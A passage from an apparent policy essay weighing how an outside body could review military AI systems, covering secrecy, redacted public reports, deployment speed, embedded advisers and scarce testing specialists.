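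Precedents answer much of the usual objection that outsiders would expose secrets. In each case, cleared people read everything and the public read an edited version. The nuclear board's staff post regular reports from inside plants that handle warhead parts. Britain published a detailed account of how an aircraft in use in a war had caught fire. The Pentagon's test office published unclassified annual reports on American weapons for decades, though the department took them down this year and has not explained why.

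Learning that a targeting system can't recognise tanks under wet netting would help an enemy far more than learning that a drum of waste was badly packed. The public version of an AI review would have to leave out such weaknesses, and readers could not judge whether the editors had also left out embarrassing findings. That is a reason to let a second body, such as a congressional committee, compare the public version with the full one.

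Speed is the harder objection to answer, and the precedents partly support the critics. Watchkeeper entered service about four years late, and meeting the new authority's rules contributed to the delay. The energy secretary has 45 days to answer a recommendation, while the Pentagon wants to deploy a new model within 30. A board working at that pace could improve the methods for testing models, but it could not judge each model before soldiers used it.

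Review can run alongside use, though. American law already requires the test office to report on major weapons that the services send into combat before testing is complete. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, want to go further and place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review continues throughout development. They argue that a review at the end comes too late for models that change with each retraining, and that if it finds a fault, engineers must redo every version built on top. Their advisers would help only when a company asked and would add no oversight. That might well produce better weapons sooner, but people who helped make a system should not judge it, as BAE's safety case for its own aircraft suggests, so somebody else would still have to repeat a sample of the tests.

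Some difficulties would remain under any of these designs. Few specialists could test a frontier model for the Pentagon, and developers and civilian regulators are trying to hire the same people. In a war, a commander may also reasonably prefer a tool that is wrong 40% of the time to no tool at all. An outside tester can't make that decision, but could make sure the commander knows the error rate.
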